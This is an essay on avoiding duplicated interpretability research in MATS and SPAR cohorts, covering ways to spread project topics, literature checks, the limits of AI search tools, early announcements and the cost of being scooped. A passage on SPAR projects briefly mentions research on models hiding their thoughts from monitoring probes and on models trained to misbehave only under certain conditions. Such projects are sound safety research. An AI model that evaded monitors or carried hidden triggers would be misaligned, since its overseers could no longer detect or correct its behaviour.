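A manager who knows one stream well can still miss a similar project in another. When MATS asked mentors that winter how to select participants better, one wanted more coordination across streams. A mostly remote participant valued conversations with another staff member because they included news of other streams' progress.

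Research managers already receive most of the information needed to catch overlaps. At the end of the second week, each could add one line per project to a shared sheet, naming the question, the model and the method. A cohort of 120 would produce at most 120 lines, which one person could sort by topic and read in an hour. Some projects won't be settled by then, but those are the easiest to change.

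### Sharing projects between mentors

Streams choose projects in different ways. In one of the summer 2026 streams on control, the mentor proposed several projects by default, and participants could pitch their own. In a cybersecurity stream, the mentors assigned the direction. The most common approach among the winter 2023–24 mentors was to shape a participant's idea without dictating it. When mentors settle on projects separately, two of them can approve the same one without knowing it. Research groups that don't communicate can also independently invent the same method, as happened with Matryoshka SAEs in late 2024.

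The "megastream" at MATS makes such comparisons routine. Its mentors share one application and often supervise projects together. At the start of the program, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitch projects they would like to see done, and participants can pitch ideas too. Participants then have about a week to try out some projects before they submit their preferences, and the organisers assign projects from the second week.

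A mentor who hears a colleague pitch a similar idea can offer to merge the two projects before anyone starts. Whoever pitched a project becomes its main mentor and others can join as co-mentors, so merging doesn't exclude anyone. Assigning projects centrally also prevents two people who like the same pitch from starting it separately. The trial week gives participants time to find an obstacle, or a paper that has already answered the question.

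Everyone in the megastream hears the same pitches, and many of the speakers work at a few organisations. The session should reduce accidental duplication, but it may do little to reduce clustering if several speakers are excited about the same recent result. MATS hasn't published a breakdown of the projects that came out of the session, so both of these claims are inferences.

### Whether interpretability's share fell

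The best later figures come from MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, one of 31 analyses of its admissions dated May 2026. The analyses are unsigned and aren't on MATS's website, but staff or others working for MATS probably wrote them, because they use its internal application records and say "we" when discussing its admissions decisions.

This analysis sorts 34 empirical streams by field and counts eight as interpretability. At least one of those eight streams was chosen by 604 applicants, and mentors ranked 41 of them. Demand was similar in two other fields. The 11 streams on dangerous capabilities had 699 applicants, of whom mentors ranked 60, and the 13 streams on control and oversight had 627, of whom mentors ranked 59. One stream counts under both interpretability and control.

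According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, mentors across the whole program ranked 189 people, of whom 126 received offers. The 41 are about 22 percent of the 189. Setting that beside the 52 percent of winter 2023–24 suggests a steep fall, but the two measures differ in several ways:

- The 52 percent counts presentations at the end of a program, and the 41 counts applicants whom mentors wanted before one began. Some of the 41 received no offer or went to another field.
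- A presentation could feature interpretability without coming from an interpretability stream. The same winter cohort's share was only 37 percent for mechanistic interpretability, so the definition alone changes the figure by 15 points.
- The count of 41 leaves out Nanda's stream, which selects people separately. It also leaves out purely theoretical streams, some of which may study how networks work.

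MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors ranked 13 of the 23 Nanda trainees who were also in the general applicant pool, apparently many through Nanda's own process. This allows a rough correction. If all 13 were headed for interpretability and none was among the 41, interpretability's share rises to 54 of 189, or about 29 percent. The share therefore probably did fall, though nobody can say by how much.

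Interpretability's share of the MATS program fell, but the number of people working on it may have stayed about the same. If each of the 63 participants in winter 2023–24 gave one presentation, about 33 presented interpretability work. If 29 percent of the 120 places in summer 2026 went to interpretability, that's about 35 people. The program may have grown mostly by adding people in other areas. That would make the portfolio more balanced, as MATS intended, but the 35 people in interpretability would be no less likely to duplicate each other's projects.

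### One mentor, one task and one deadline

A mentor's entry process can affect far more projects than the mentor supervises. When Nanda opened applications for summer 2025 that February, he published the research directions he was excited about, because he thought people who weren't applying might also want them. They fell under six headings:

- models that reason at length before answering
- SAEs, about which he was by then less enthusiastic
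- model diffing
- behaviour relevant to safety, such as how a model pictures its user
- practical tasks on which interpretability might beat simpler methods
- tests of the field's basic assumptions

Some of his questions were specific enough to start that afternoon. One was whether a reasoning model gives the same output if a researcher keeps the first few lines of its reasoning and has it regenerate the rest.

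Applicants to Nanda's next round, in August 2025, had to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on a mechanistic interpretability problem of their choice, plus up to two more hours on a summary. Nanda accepted any topic but said he would be more excited about work that matched his interests, and he supplied a long list of suggested problems. He also wrote that his ideal application would teach him something new. This gives applicants who want to stand out a reason to choose a problem that isn't on the list, though cautious applicants still have a reason to use it.

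Applicants work on this task at the same time and can't see each other's choices, so some will pick the same problem by chance. Nanda hasn't said how many people apply or how many use his list, so outsiders can't estimate how often this happens.

Such overlap does little harm to selection. It may even help, because a mentor can compare two applicants more fairly if they attempted the same problem. The overlap does more harm when applicants continue the work after applying. Some unsuccessful applicants have told Nanda that the task convinced them to pursue a research career, and the project they know best at that point is the one they just submitted.

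About 32 applicants enter a five-week online phase that ends with a two-week research sprint in pairs, and about eight of them go on to write a paper under Nanda. In winter 2023–24, the successful pairs continued their sprint projects. In summer 2025, Nanda also helped eight to ten people who hadn't advanced to the research phase turn their sprint projects into papers, and five found other mentors in the same cohort. Conmy has said he will interview people from the sprint whom Nanda doesn't take. Nanda's former trainees thus bring his ideas about what is worth studying to other streams.

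One mentor can see the projects of all 16 or so pairs in a sprint, which probably reduces the risk of accidental duplication. But the same mentor's judgement influences every project, so they are more likely to cluster around the same topics. This is a good use of 32 people if Nanda is right about which topics are promising. He came to think he had been wrong about some of the SAE work, and a mistake like that misdirects the whole group and can start a fad in the wider field.

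There is little direct evidence of what applicants chose, because nobody has published a count of their topics. One reader of the February list replied that AI was moving so quickly that anyone who took up such a question would probably be the only person looking at it. But the list was public and aimed at hundreds of ambitious newcomers. If others shared that reader's view, they had little reason to check whether someone else was working on the same question.

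Halfway through summer 2025, Nanda described the work of some of his eight participants. Some had developed new ways to interpret reasoning models, the first heading on his February list. Others had helped explain emergent misalignment, which wasn't on the list and which researchers first reported also in February. These participants had been selected and had a mentor's guidance, so the unsuccessful applicants may have chosen quite different topics. Nanda could find out by adding a "topic" field to the application form and publishing the totals.

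A single deadline can also lead applicants to choose similar projects. Those who start in the same month have read the same recent papers, and none of them has finished results that the others could find. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) gave a separate deadline for Nanda's stream of 23 December, nearly four weeks before the general one. That notice went to a mailing list for researchers in discrete mathematics and algorithms. Advertising there may increase the variety of projects more than changing the date does, since it reaches people who haven't all read the same interpretability guides.

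In 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year, with the first autumn cohort scheduled for 28 September to 4 December (MATS, 2026). Fewer people have to start at once when cohorts are more frequent, and each cohort can build on the last if the earlier projects are public by then. If they aren't, newcomers may repeat work that finished a few weeks earlier. MATS also changed its general application for empirical research. In a later round, applicants took one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill before choosing streams, so they didn't all have to begin a research project to apply.

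### Counting the effective number of topics

Program staff who want to know whether a cohort is well spread need something better than the number of topics on a list. If ten projects cover five topics but six of them are on the same one, "five topics" gives the wrong impression. A better measure is the effective number of topics:

1 / Σp²

Here p is each topic's share of the projects, and Σ means adding up over all topics. The sum Σp² is the chance that two projects drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, are on the same topic. If k topics are equally common, this chance is 1/k, so the formula 1/Σp² gives k. Ecologists use the same formula to measure how many species are common in a habitat.

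If ten projects are split evenly over five topics, each topic has a share of 0.2. The squared shares add up to 0.2, so the score is 1/0.2 = 5. If one topic has six projects and the other four have one each, the squared shares add up to 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40. The score is then 1/0.40 = 2.5, which means the cohort is as concentrated as if its projects were split evenly over two and a half topics.

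The largest topic's share of projects limits the score. If interpretability counts as a single topic with 52 percent of the projects, the score can't exceed 1/0.52², or about 3.7, however varied the rest of the cohort is. If its share is 29 percent, the limit is about 12. Staff who want a more varied cohort will therefore usually gain more from shrinking the largest topic than from adding another small one.

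Application counts are a poor measure of how projects are spread across a cohort. The 9,143 applications in summer 2026 had an effective number of about 39 streams out of 46. That looks very even, although Sharkey's stream received 396 applications and the least popular received 51. The effective number is high because most people applied to many streams. First choices would better indicate demand, but finding out where people ended up requires looking at the projects themselves.

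### Shared topics and shared questions at SPAR

SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026, each with a short description and some topic tags. Nineteen have the tag "mechanistic interpretability" and six others have "developmental interpretability", which is about how training shapes a model's internals. Two of those six are about making a model's calculations reproducible, which leaves 23 interpretability projects, or 17 percent of the list. The tags miss a few others, such as a project offered by Arditi, who reported the refusal result. It uses a model's activations to search for its strange behaviours, but its only tag is "alignment".

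Sorting the 23 by what they try to find out or build gives seven topics.

| Topic | Projects |
|---|---|
| Signs of misbehaviour in a model's internals | 6 |
| What models believe, want or assume about their users | 5 |
| New tools for taking models apart | 5 |
| What training changes inside a model | 3 |
| AI agents that read circuits | 2 |
| Reasoning that models hide | 1 |
| Very small networks | 1 |

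The squares of these counts add up to 101, so the effective number of topics is 23²/101, or about 5.2 out of a possible 7. That is a fairly even spread, but it depends on how the projects are sorted. One of the six projects on misbehaviour is about whether models can hide their thoughts from probes. Moving it to the topic of hidden reasoning raises the effective number to 5.7.

The level of detail in the categories matters much more. Merging the seven topics into four broad ones lowers the score to about 3.6. Treating every project as its own topic, except for the two about agents that read circuits, raises it to about 21. A score is therefore useful only for comparing cohorts that staff have sorted in the same way. Staff should fix the categories before looking at the projects, and have two people sort the projects separately to see how much the score depends on the sorter.

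The descriptions also show that projects can share a topic without duplicating each other. Among the six projects on misbehaviour, one looks for internal signatures of deception and power-seeking to stop an agent before it acts. Another builds probes that detect when a model is planning far ahead. A third examines whether poisoned training data leaves a consistent trace inside a model. The project on hiding thoughts from probes bears directly on the first two, because a monitor is much less useful if a model can learn to evade it. A fifth creates models that misbehave only under certain conditions, and the other projects could use these models as test cases. These groups have more to gain from exchanging models and results than from changing topics.

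The three projects on training are also distinct. One traces changes in a model's behaviour to particular training data. Another tries to make the update readable, so a researcher can see what is new in the trained model. The third trains only selected parts of a model to influence how it generalises.

The two projects on agents that read circuits are the closest match. Georg Lange proposed AI agents that read attribution graphs, pick out the important parts and describe what they do, following an earlier SPAR project in which his team had built agents to explain single components. Sriram Balasubramanian proposed agents that analyse circuits to detect unsafe behaviour and suggest ways to remove it. Lange wanted explanations that people can read, while Balasubramanian wanted a real-time monitor. But both teams would first have to build an agent that can make sense of a graph with thousands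 of nodes, and might each spend a few weeks on the same engineering.

Anyone who read the two project descriptions would have noticed the overlap within minutes, but a tag count wouldn't have distinguished this pair from the other 17 projects with the same tag. SPAR publishes its projects before applications open, so staff could have introduced the two mentors before either recruited a team. The mentors could then have agreed to share the circuit-reading part, or to build it in two ways and compare the results.

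Mentors can also divide a topic deliberately. Two other SPAR projects study inoculation prompting, a training technique meant to stop a model that learns one bad habit from becoming worse in general. Maxime Riche and Daniel Tan mentor both. One project looks for the technique's drawbacks, and the other tries to predict when it will work. Because they share mentors, neither team is likely to repeat the other's experiments by accident, even though a count of topics would make the area look crowded.

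## Checking whether a question is already taken

Program staff can compare the projects in one cohort, but they can't compare them with everything else people in the field have done or are doing. Newcomers have to do that themselves, roughly in this order:

1. Write the question down in one sentence.
2. Search papers and forum posts for it, using the vocabulary of several research communities.
3. Read the nearest paper, the work it cites and the later work that cites it.
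4. Look for claims on open-problem lists.
5. Ask the authors of the nearest work, or a mentor, whether anyone has done it or is doing it.

Asking researchers comes last because the earlier steps make the question precise. They can say in a minute whether anyone has repeated a particular experiment on a newer model, but a request for untouched SAE topics takes much longer to answer, and everyone who sends one may get the same suggestion.

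### Working through a question about SAEs

Suppose a newcomer wonders whether an SAE trained on a language model's activations gives each meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "bank", its own component.

It helps to break that sentence into parts. *ScholarStack* (2026), a system for AI research agents, has the agent split a proposed contribution into problem, mechanism and setting before comparing it with earlier papers. Here the problem is ambiguous words, the mechanism is an SAE, and the setting is the inside of a modern language model. If an earlier paper matches two parts and differs on the third, the newcomer knows what is left to do.

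People who hope nobody has taken their question may stop looking after the first search that finds nothing. The literature agent in *pAI/MSc* (2026), a system for research on machine learning theory, instead assumes that somebody already knows the main result and looks for the evidence.

Searching for "sparse autoencoder" (SAE) turns up plenty of recent work. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of interpretability research on language models, cites 11 follow-ups from 2024 alone to Anthropic's 2023 SAE results. One of the 11 is a tweet announcing a set of trained SAEs, which a search of papers would miss. It also cites seven papers on sparse encoding from 2018 to 2023 that came from academic research on natural language processing. A newcomer who looks only at work since SAEs became popular won't see most of those seven, but searching for other terms turns up older work.

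| Search terms | Where they lead |
|---|---|
| sparse autoencoder, SAE | interpretability work since 2023 |
| sparse encoding | NLP papers since 2018 |
| polysemous words, superposition | a 2016 study of word embeddings |
| entanglement, disentanglement | machine learning research since 2012 |
| distributed coding | a 1989 study |

The 2016 study by Arora and colleagues is the closest match in the table. It dealt with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, and described the embeddings of words with several meanings as being in superposition. The study addresses the same problem as the newcomer's, but in a different setting, because it predates today's language models. The newcomer can now ask a narrower question, which is whether the findings about word embeddings also hold for the activations inside a modern model.

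The next step is to follow citations in both directions, which finds papers that use words the newcomer would never have searched for. This fails where authors didn't cite each other. An influential 2020 article by Chris Olah and colleagues on neurons that respond to several unrelated things mentioned the research on entanglement without citing any of it, so a newcomer couldn't find that research through its reference list. A 2022 article from some of the same researchers covered the earlier work much more thoroughly. The search is therefore more reliable if it starts from two or three closely related papers, including a recent one, and from a survey if there is one.

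Open-problem lists add little in this case. Nanda's has nothing on SAEs, and Apollo Research's does but is more than two years old.

The remaining option is to ask experts, who often know of work that a search would miss, as the replies to Apollo's list showed. But people know their own community best. Someone who has trained SAEs since 2023 may have heard about every current project without having read the NLP papers from 2018. For this question, the newcomer should write to one person from each community.

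### How much checking a project deserves

Nanda tells beginners not to worry about novelty in their first throwaway projects, because the purpose is to learn. Before they start longer projects, he wants them to check whether the work has already been done. He calls accidentally repeating finished work a common mistake in mechanistic interpretability, and thinks people have much less excuse for it now that AI-powered literature reviews are available. He makes an exception for deliberate replication, including attempts to show that earlier work was shoddy.

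A rough calculation supports this advice. Let p be the chance that somebody has already answered the question, d the chance that a check would discover this, and L the number of working days the newcomer would otherwise waste. The check then saves, on average,

p × d × L days

If p is 20 percent and d is 50 percent, a check saves six days on a three-month project, one day on a two-week sprint, and about an hour and a half on a two-day exercise. The last figure is too high, since the newcomer learns from the exercise whether or not it is new. The percentages are illustrative, and p will be higher for an obvious extension of a famous paper.

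Newcomers drop most projects after the sprint, so it makes sense to spend an hour or two checking before it and to do the full check only when deciding whether to continue. By then the newcomer can also describe the question more exactly.

Checking whether a question is taken can't show whether it is worth answering. A reader of Nanda's guide asked how a beginner can tell whether an unexplored question covers new ground or will only confirm something "obvious". The reader pointed out that papers mostly contain results their authors found useful or interesting, so the literature shows little of what experts consider too dull to publish. Nanda replied that this takes research taste, which improves with time, and that beginners should not care about it and should concentrate on learning to do anything at all.

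That is a good answer for someone doing practice projects, but less so for someone about to spend three months on one question. That person could also use the message in step five to ask what result the expert expects. If two experts confidently predict the same result and give the same reason, confirming it will probably teach little. The experiment is more likely to be worth doing if they disagree.

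### Earlier work under other names

Searches for earlier work sometimes fail because the work was never made public, or appears only as a figure in a paper about something else. They also fail when researchers use different words for the same thing. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that people who studied interpretability for safety reasons had become isolated and had renamed or reinvented several existing ideas.

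Casper's most detailed example was superposition. Since 2012, machine learning researchers had studied how networks mix several concepts in the same neurons, which they called entanglement. By 2022 there was enough of this work to fill a survey. Safety researchers took up the subject in 2017 and came to use the terms polysemanticity and superposition. Casper thought the two groups were working on the same problems without learning much from each other.

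Casper made a smaller complaint about the name of contrast-consistent search, a 2022 method that used a model's activations to predict when it would say something dishonest. He would have called it contrastive probing, which would have pointed readers to the existing research on probes. He also objected to advice he had often heard, that junior researchers should read little and dive into projects.

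Some readers thought he had overstated his case. One replied that groups often study the same idea under different names, and that their different perspectives can be useful. This reader argued that groups do the same technical work much less often, and wanted to see an older paper on entanglement that made the same points as the safety researchers and ran similar experiments. Another agreed that research on circuits might learn from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, but thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word for the resemblance.

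Casper answered that his main concern was the confusion and redundant work caused by the line of research the articles had started, rather than their missing citations. He said the difference in terminology had confused and limited him. He also thought disentanglement research had produced valuable methods for building more interpretable models, while the safety community had not.

He didn't name two experiments that matched, so his examples are better evidence that safety researchers overlooked useful methods than that they repeated particular results. Newcomers checking the literature should still take the warning seriously, because an unfamiliar name makes a finished answer just as hard to find as a useful method.

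Researchers may know earlier work well and still not cite it. In the same discussion, one reader suggested that causal scrubbing, a way to test explanations of a model's workings, was another idea academics had already had. One of the people who developed it replied that the team had known the academic work well, considered their own method importantly different, and had forgotten to cite the earlier work.

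Saphra and Wiegreffe explain how the communities came to be separate. NLP researchers were analysing the insides of language models by 2016, and had a popular workshop on the subject from 2018. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for research on image models, where it marked a clear break from the usual method of highlighting the pixels that most influenced a model's answer. When his group and others turned to language models in 2021, researchers in that field were already pursuing similar aims with similar methods.

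The newer community came mostly from outside NLP, and many of its members were worried about existential risk from AI. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums, Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know the newer community was growing, and some later publicly complained that it kept rediscovering their tools.

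Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. In a 2022 guide, Nanda credited the technique to a paper from that year, but two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that the readings on language models in popular tutorials often go back only to 2021 or 2022. Newcomers who learn from these tutorials don't know the search terms they need to find older work.

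The split has narrowed, since many NLP researchers have adopted the word "mechanistic" and some from the newer community now publish at academic conferences. This makes recent work easier to find from either side, but older papers still use the older terms.

### What AI search tools miss

AI tools can help with the vocabulary problem by suggesting terms a newcomer has never met. In recent tests, these tools were good at finding a few relevant papers but often missed others.

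In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested five tools on a literature the researchers already knew completely, the 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern. The best tool found 42 articles, and all five together found 57. Much of the problem was access. Logging in through a university library raised one tool's total from 42 to 82 and another's from 15 to 79. This barrier matters less for newcomers to interpretability, where most papers are free to read. But the tools in this test had the exact phrase to look for, and someone checking a research question often doesn't. The tools also found 78 percent of the articles published since 2020 but only 48 percent of those from 1995 to 2019, so relying on one could reinforce the tutorials' bias towards recent work.

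Tests on computer science papers gave similar results. In *INSPIRE*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026) took 476 published papers, described the problem each one addressed without revealing the solution, and asked AI agents to find the earlier work that the paper had built on. The best agent found 21.5 percent of it on average. It found at least one of the right papers for 72 percent of the problems. Among problems with at least three right papers, it found three or more for only 32 percent. Most of the missed papers never appeared in the agents' search results. *TaxoBench* (2026) compared the papers agents found on a topic with those that experts had cited. The best agent found about 21 percent of the cited papers, and newer agents in a later test found at most 25 percent.

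Checking a question should be easier than the *INSPIRE* task, because newcomers can describe the method they plan to use and need only one closely related paper to start following citations. These tools are therefore useful for the second step of the procedure, but an empty result doesn't prove that the question is open.

Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six leading models whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions, mostly about machine learning. The questions came from newly accepted conference papers, which he hid from the models. When GPT-6-Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98 percent of the questions unstudied. Its ordinary answers stated this plainly only 8 percent of the time. Usually they acknowledged that the question was open but described related papers as having already done most of the research. The other five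 models did this less often.

The models also exaggerated what particular papers had done. In 43 cases a model described a paper as answering the question or as falling short in only one respect, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. When Zyskind had the models check the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions. A newcomer who reads only the first answer may drop a good project. That risk is still unmeasured, because Zyskind had other AI models read the answers in place of researchers. These stand-ins often advised explaining what was new about a project, but recommended dropping one only once in 240 answers.

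Calling an answered question open is the more serious mistake for duplication. Zyskind also tested the models on questions that a published paper had already answered. When he supplied the paper, they nearly always said that somebody had studied the question. When he withheld it and the model didn't remember it, GPT-6-Astra said so for only 3 of 14 questions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 3 of 12. Those samples are small, but a newcomer's AI assistant is in the same position when a result exists only in a forum post or last month's preprint.

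Given these results, a newcomer can use a model better by opening a new session after the first search, supplying the papers, and asking for a yes or no with a probability. The newcomer can then ask, separately for each close paper, which parts of the question it leaves unanswered. When Zyskind built answers from separate judgments like these, GPT-6-Astra plainly reported 95 percent of open questions as open, up from 8 percent. Of the five phrasings he tried, "Is this research question novel?" produced the largest gap between the model's judgment and its answer.

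Asking a model to rate novelty is less reliable still. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) had models compare pairs of research ideas. Telling a model that expert reviewers had found only one of the two ideas novel, without saying which, could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs. Giving the models related papers helped little. The models tested were somewhat older than today's best, but newcomers can avoid the problem with any model by asking it for the closest papers and judging for themselves how their idea differs.

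Questions proposed by an AI system need an especially careful check. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-generated research documents. The experts concluded that 24 percent of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it without crediting it.

### Checking again as papers accumulate

Most interpretability papers published outside the forums appear first on arXiv, a free online server for research papers. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, compared with 20,569 two years earlier and 9,869 in September 2016 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). The Chinese technology journalist 闻乐 (2026) reported that the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while the others roughly doubled. Many interpretability papers go into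 the related machine learning category, so their numbers may have grown less.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has accepted at most two new papers a month from each submitter. It introduced the cap in response to a flood of AI-written work, including what it called "thin papers of narrow scope". The cap hasn't yet reduced total submissions, which reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

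The cap will rarely affect someone writing a first paper, but arXiv's endorsement rule and moderation delays might. According to Gault (2026), since January 2026 arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and overloaded moderators can delay good papers for days or weeks. Some newcomers' results will therefore reach arXiv late, and others will appear only on a forum or a personal site. A search limited to arXiv is most likely to miss work by other newcomers, who are also the people most likely to have chosen the same question.

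At October's rate, about 95,000 papers across all subjects will appear during a ten-week project. A newcomer who saves the search terms from the first check can rerun them in a few minutes, once halfway through the project and once before writing up. An automatic alert for new papers that cite the most closely related existing paper takes even less effort.

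## Announcing work in progress and using community channels

Work in progress rarely shows up in a literature search, so other people usually learn of it from an announcement on a forum or in a chat channel. The announcement may lead others to avoid the question, bring in a collaborator, or prompt many people to try the same thing. The effect depends largely on what the author writes, when they post it and who sees it.

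### Writing the announcement

A useful announcement gives the question, the method, the model, the date, the stage the work has reached and a way to contact the author, and it mentions whether the author wants help. The newcomer who checked the literature on ambiguous words might write:

> 1 December 2026. I'm testing whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives each meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "bank", its own component. I'm using public SAEs for Gemma 3 4B and 50 English words, and I'm not looking at other languages. The closest earlier work I've found is the 2016 study of word embeddings by Arora and colleagues. I've tried five words so far, with mixed results. I'll decide by 15 December whether to continue, and I'll update this post either way. I'd welcome a collaborator who has trained SAEs. You can reply here or email me at the address in my profile.

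Because the author promised to decide by 15 December, anyone who finds no update in January can assume that the question is free. The sentence about other languages limits the claim to the work the author plans to do. If the author had written only "I'm working on SAEs and word meaning", a reader with a different experiment in mind might have stayed away unnecessarily.

Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim described their work in progress in a notice in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), the April newsletter of Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. They were trying to explain individual weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in a small OpenAI model in which most weights are zero. They picked nonzero weights at random, set each one to zero and measured how much the model's output changed.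 They would count a weight as explained if they could write a short program that correctly predicted when it mattered. They had also put their first case studies online. Anyone planning a similar project could quickly tell whether it overlapped with theirs, though they didn't mention whether they wanted help.

Large labs announce early work too. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the interpretability team asked readers to treat its notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The team expected to publish more on some of the topics within months and thought it would probably never write a paper on others. A newcomer who picks one of the first group starts behind a full-time team, whereas the rest are largely open for someone else to take up.

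### Choosing when to announce

| Stage | What an announcement can prevent | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Almost all of another person's wasted work | The author soon drops the project, or a faster group takes the idea |
| First results | Most of the wasted work | Early mistakes spread, and many people try the same next step |
| Just before publication | Two groups publishing without citing each other | The other group has already done the work |

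An early announcement saves the most work in principle, but the gain from posting on the first day is small. Suppose a project lasts T weeks and a second person is equally likely to start the same one at any time during those weeks. If the first person announces after a weeks, and the second sees the announcement at once and stops, the second person wastes on average

a² / (2T) weeks

For a 12-week project, the wasted work is six weeks if the first person waits until the end to announce it, about three working days if they announce after four weeks, and less than one day if they announce after two. Because the waste grows with the square of the delay, a short wait wastes very little of other people's time.

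Most newcomers' projects end with the first sprint, so most announcements made at the idea stage would be about work that soon stops. Waiting until the sprint ends and the author has decided to continue also avoids most of these false alarms, which makes it a good default.

*On open-science research labs on discord, and getting more people*, an overview of groups that do research together on the chat platform Discord, reports that ideas alone usually get little response there, especially when they come from newcomers. It recommends showing some progress first, such as code, a reading list or a solid write-up. It also reports that many projects are abandoned very early, often because members stop taking part.

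When members of the open research group EleutherAI shared a notebook for making images from text, it drew so much interest that people produced many variants and tweaks (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022, *EleutherAI*). This was good for the method, but anyone who shares working code this way should expect several people to try the obvious next experiment at once. Listing a few different next steps, and asking people to reply with the one they have chosen, would spread them out.

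### An interim report that others followed up

The best-documented case of announcing work in progress in interpretability is the report that helped start the wave of research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun, who worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, published *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Researchers at Anthropic had recently found evidence for superposition, and the Conjecture team wanted a way to undo it.

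The team made artificial activations from known directions so that it could check what an SAE recovered. It chose twice as many random directions as the data had dimensions and added up a few of them to make each example. It then trained an SAE on the examples and compared each true direction with the closest one the SAE had learned. With a suitable penalty on the number of active components, the SAE recovered nearly all the true directions. This slightly surprised the team, and a couple of other researchers working on the problem hadn't expected it either. Results from a small real language model looked different enough that the team couldn't tell whether the method had worked there.

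The team published anyway so that others could build on the artificial-data result in parallel, and left out the code to save time. In April 2023 it posted *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, explaining that it had spent little time on the project since the first report. If the three members had waited for a finished paper, the main finding would have stayed private for at least those four months.

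*[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, posted on 2 June 2023, repeated Conjecture's experiment on artificial data and released new code, because the original code belonged to the company. It also mentioned replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. The replicators listed three next steps: small language models, an automated test of whether the components were easier to interpret than neurons, and larger models. They invited anyone with similar plans to get in touch. Posts on the first two steps appeared within seven weeks.

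In September 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, applied SAEs to real language models. Sharkey supervised the project, and Cunningham was affiliated with MATS. Anthropic published its own SAE paper, by Bricken and colleagues, shortly afterwards. Sharkey later described the two papers as complementary and thought they partly justified Conjecture's policy of publishing quick, rough results, a policy some people had criticised.

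Sharkey, judging his own work, estimated that the interim report had brought this line of research forward by between 0.1 and 4 months. The low end, about three days, allows that others might soon have done the same work anyway. Bricken, for example, had already published work in 2022 on related networks that learn sparse features, and he had commented on Conjecture's report. The case is therefore stronger evidence that an early report can attract follow-up work than that it greatly speeds up a field.

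The report also spread some mistakes. While working on the Cunningham paper, Logan Smith noticed that the team had scaled the penalty in a way that made good training settings harder to find. Sharkey regretted including an estimate that a small model's activations, with 256 dimensions, might contain more than 100,000 features. The team had called the evidence very weak, but he had the impression that many readers took the number too seriously. People who announce early results can avoid this by leaving out any figure they wouldn't want others to repeat.

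Anyone who followed up the report in 2023 was working on an uncrowded topic. Two years later, Nanda was calling incremental SAE work a fad. The report was only one cause of the crowding, since Anthropic's papers and demonstrations reached far more people, but an announcement that keeps recruiting others will tend to concentrate them on the same topic.

### What scooping costs

Many researchers hesitate to announce unfinished work because they fear being scooped, which means another group publishes the same result first. The best measurements of scooping come from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of these structures, in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. Journals require scientists to upload a structure to the archive before they will publish it.

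The archive records when a team deposits a structure and when it becomes public, usually two to six months later. Until then, competitors can't see it. Hill and Stein looked for cases in which a second team deposited the same or a very similar protein before the first team's version became public. Both teams had finished independently in these cases, so the difference in their later success shows roughly how much a team loses by coming second. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects.

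The teams that came second did worse, though not disastrously:

- Their projects were 2.6 percent less likely to reach publication.
- Their papers received 21 percent fewer citations, which left them with 44 percent of the pair's total. Most of the gap came from publication in less prominent journals.
- Five years later, their members were about 6 percent less likely to be depositing structures.

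Hill and Stein asked 822 scientists to imagine they had just submitted a paper. On average, the scientists put the chance of being scooped before publication at 27 percent and the resulting loss of citations at 59 percent, much higher than the 3 percent and 21 percent suggested by the archive data. Multiplying the chance by the loss gives an expected loss of about 16 percent of citations from the scientists' estimates and 0.6 percent from the data, a 25-fold difference. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not."

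Newcomers have more to lose than these averages suggest. Being scooped reduced citations to a scientist's later work by 34 percent for novices and 16 percent for veterans. Reputation also affected how credit was divided. When a little-known lab competed with a well-known one, it received 35 percent of the pair's citations if it came second and only 46 percent if it came first.

In a similar case involving SAEs, a reader reviewing Conjecture's report mistook it for a reproduction of Anthropic's results. When another commenter pointed out that the report had come first, the reviewer apologised and said they were now more impressed. The date on the public post made the order easy to confirm. An early announcement can therefore help a newcomer without a famous employer keep credit for their work, although it can also put that credit at risk.

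We can't tell from these figures whether announcing a project makes scooping more likely. Structural biologists are unusually secretive, and 80 percent of those surveyed rarely or never shared findings before journal publication. Most of the losing teams in the study didn't know they were competing with another team. A newcomer who posts an idea on a forum gives potential competitors information that these teams kept private.

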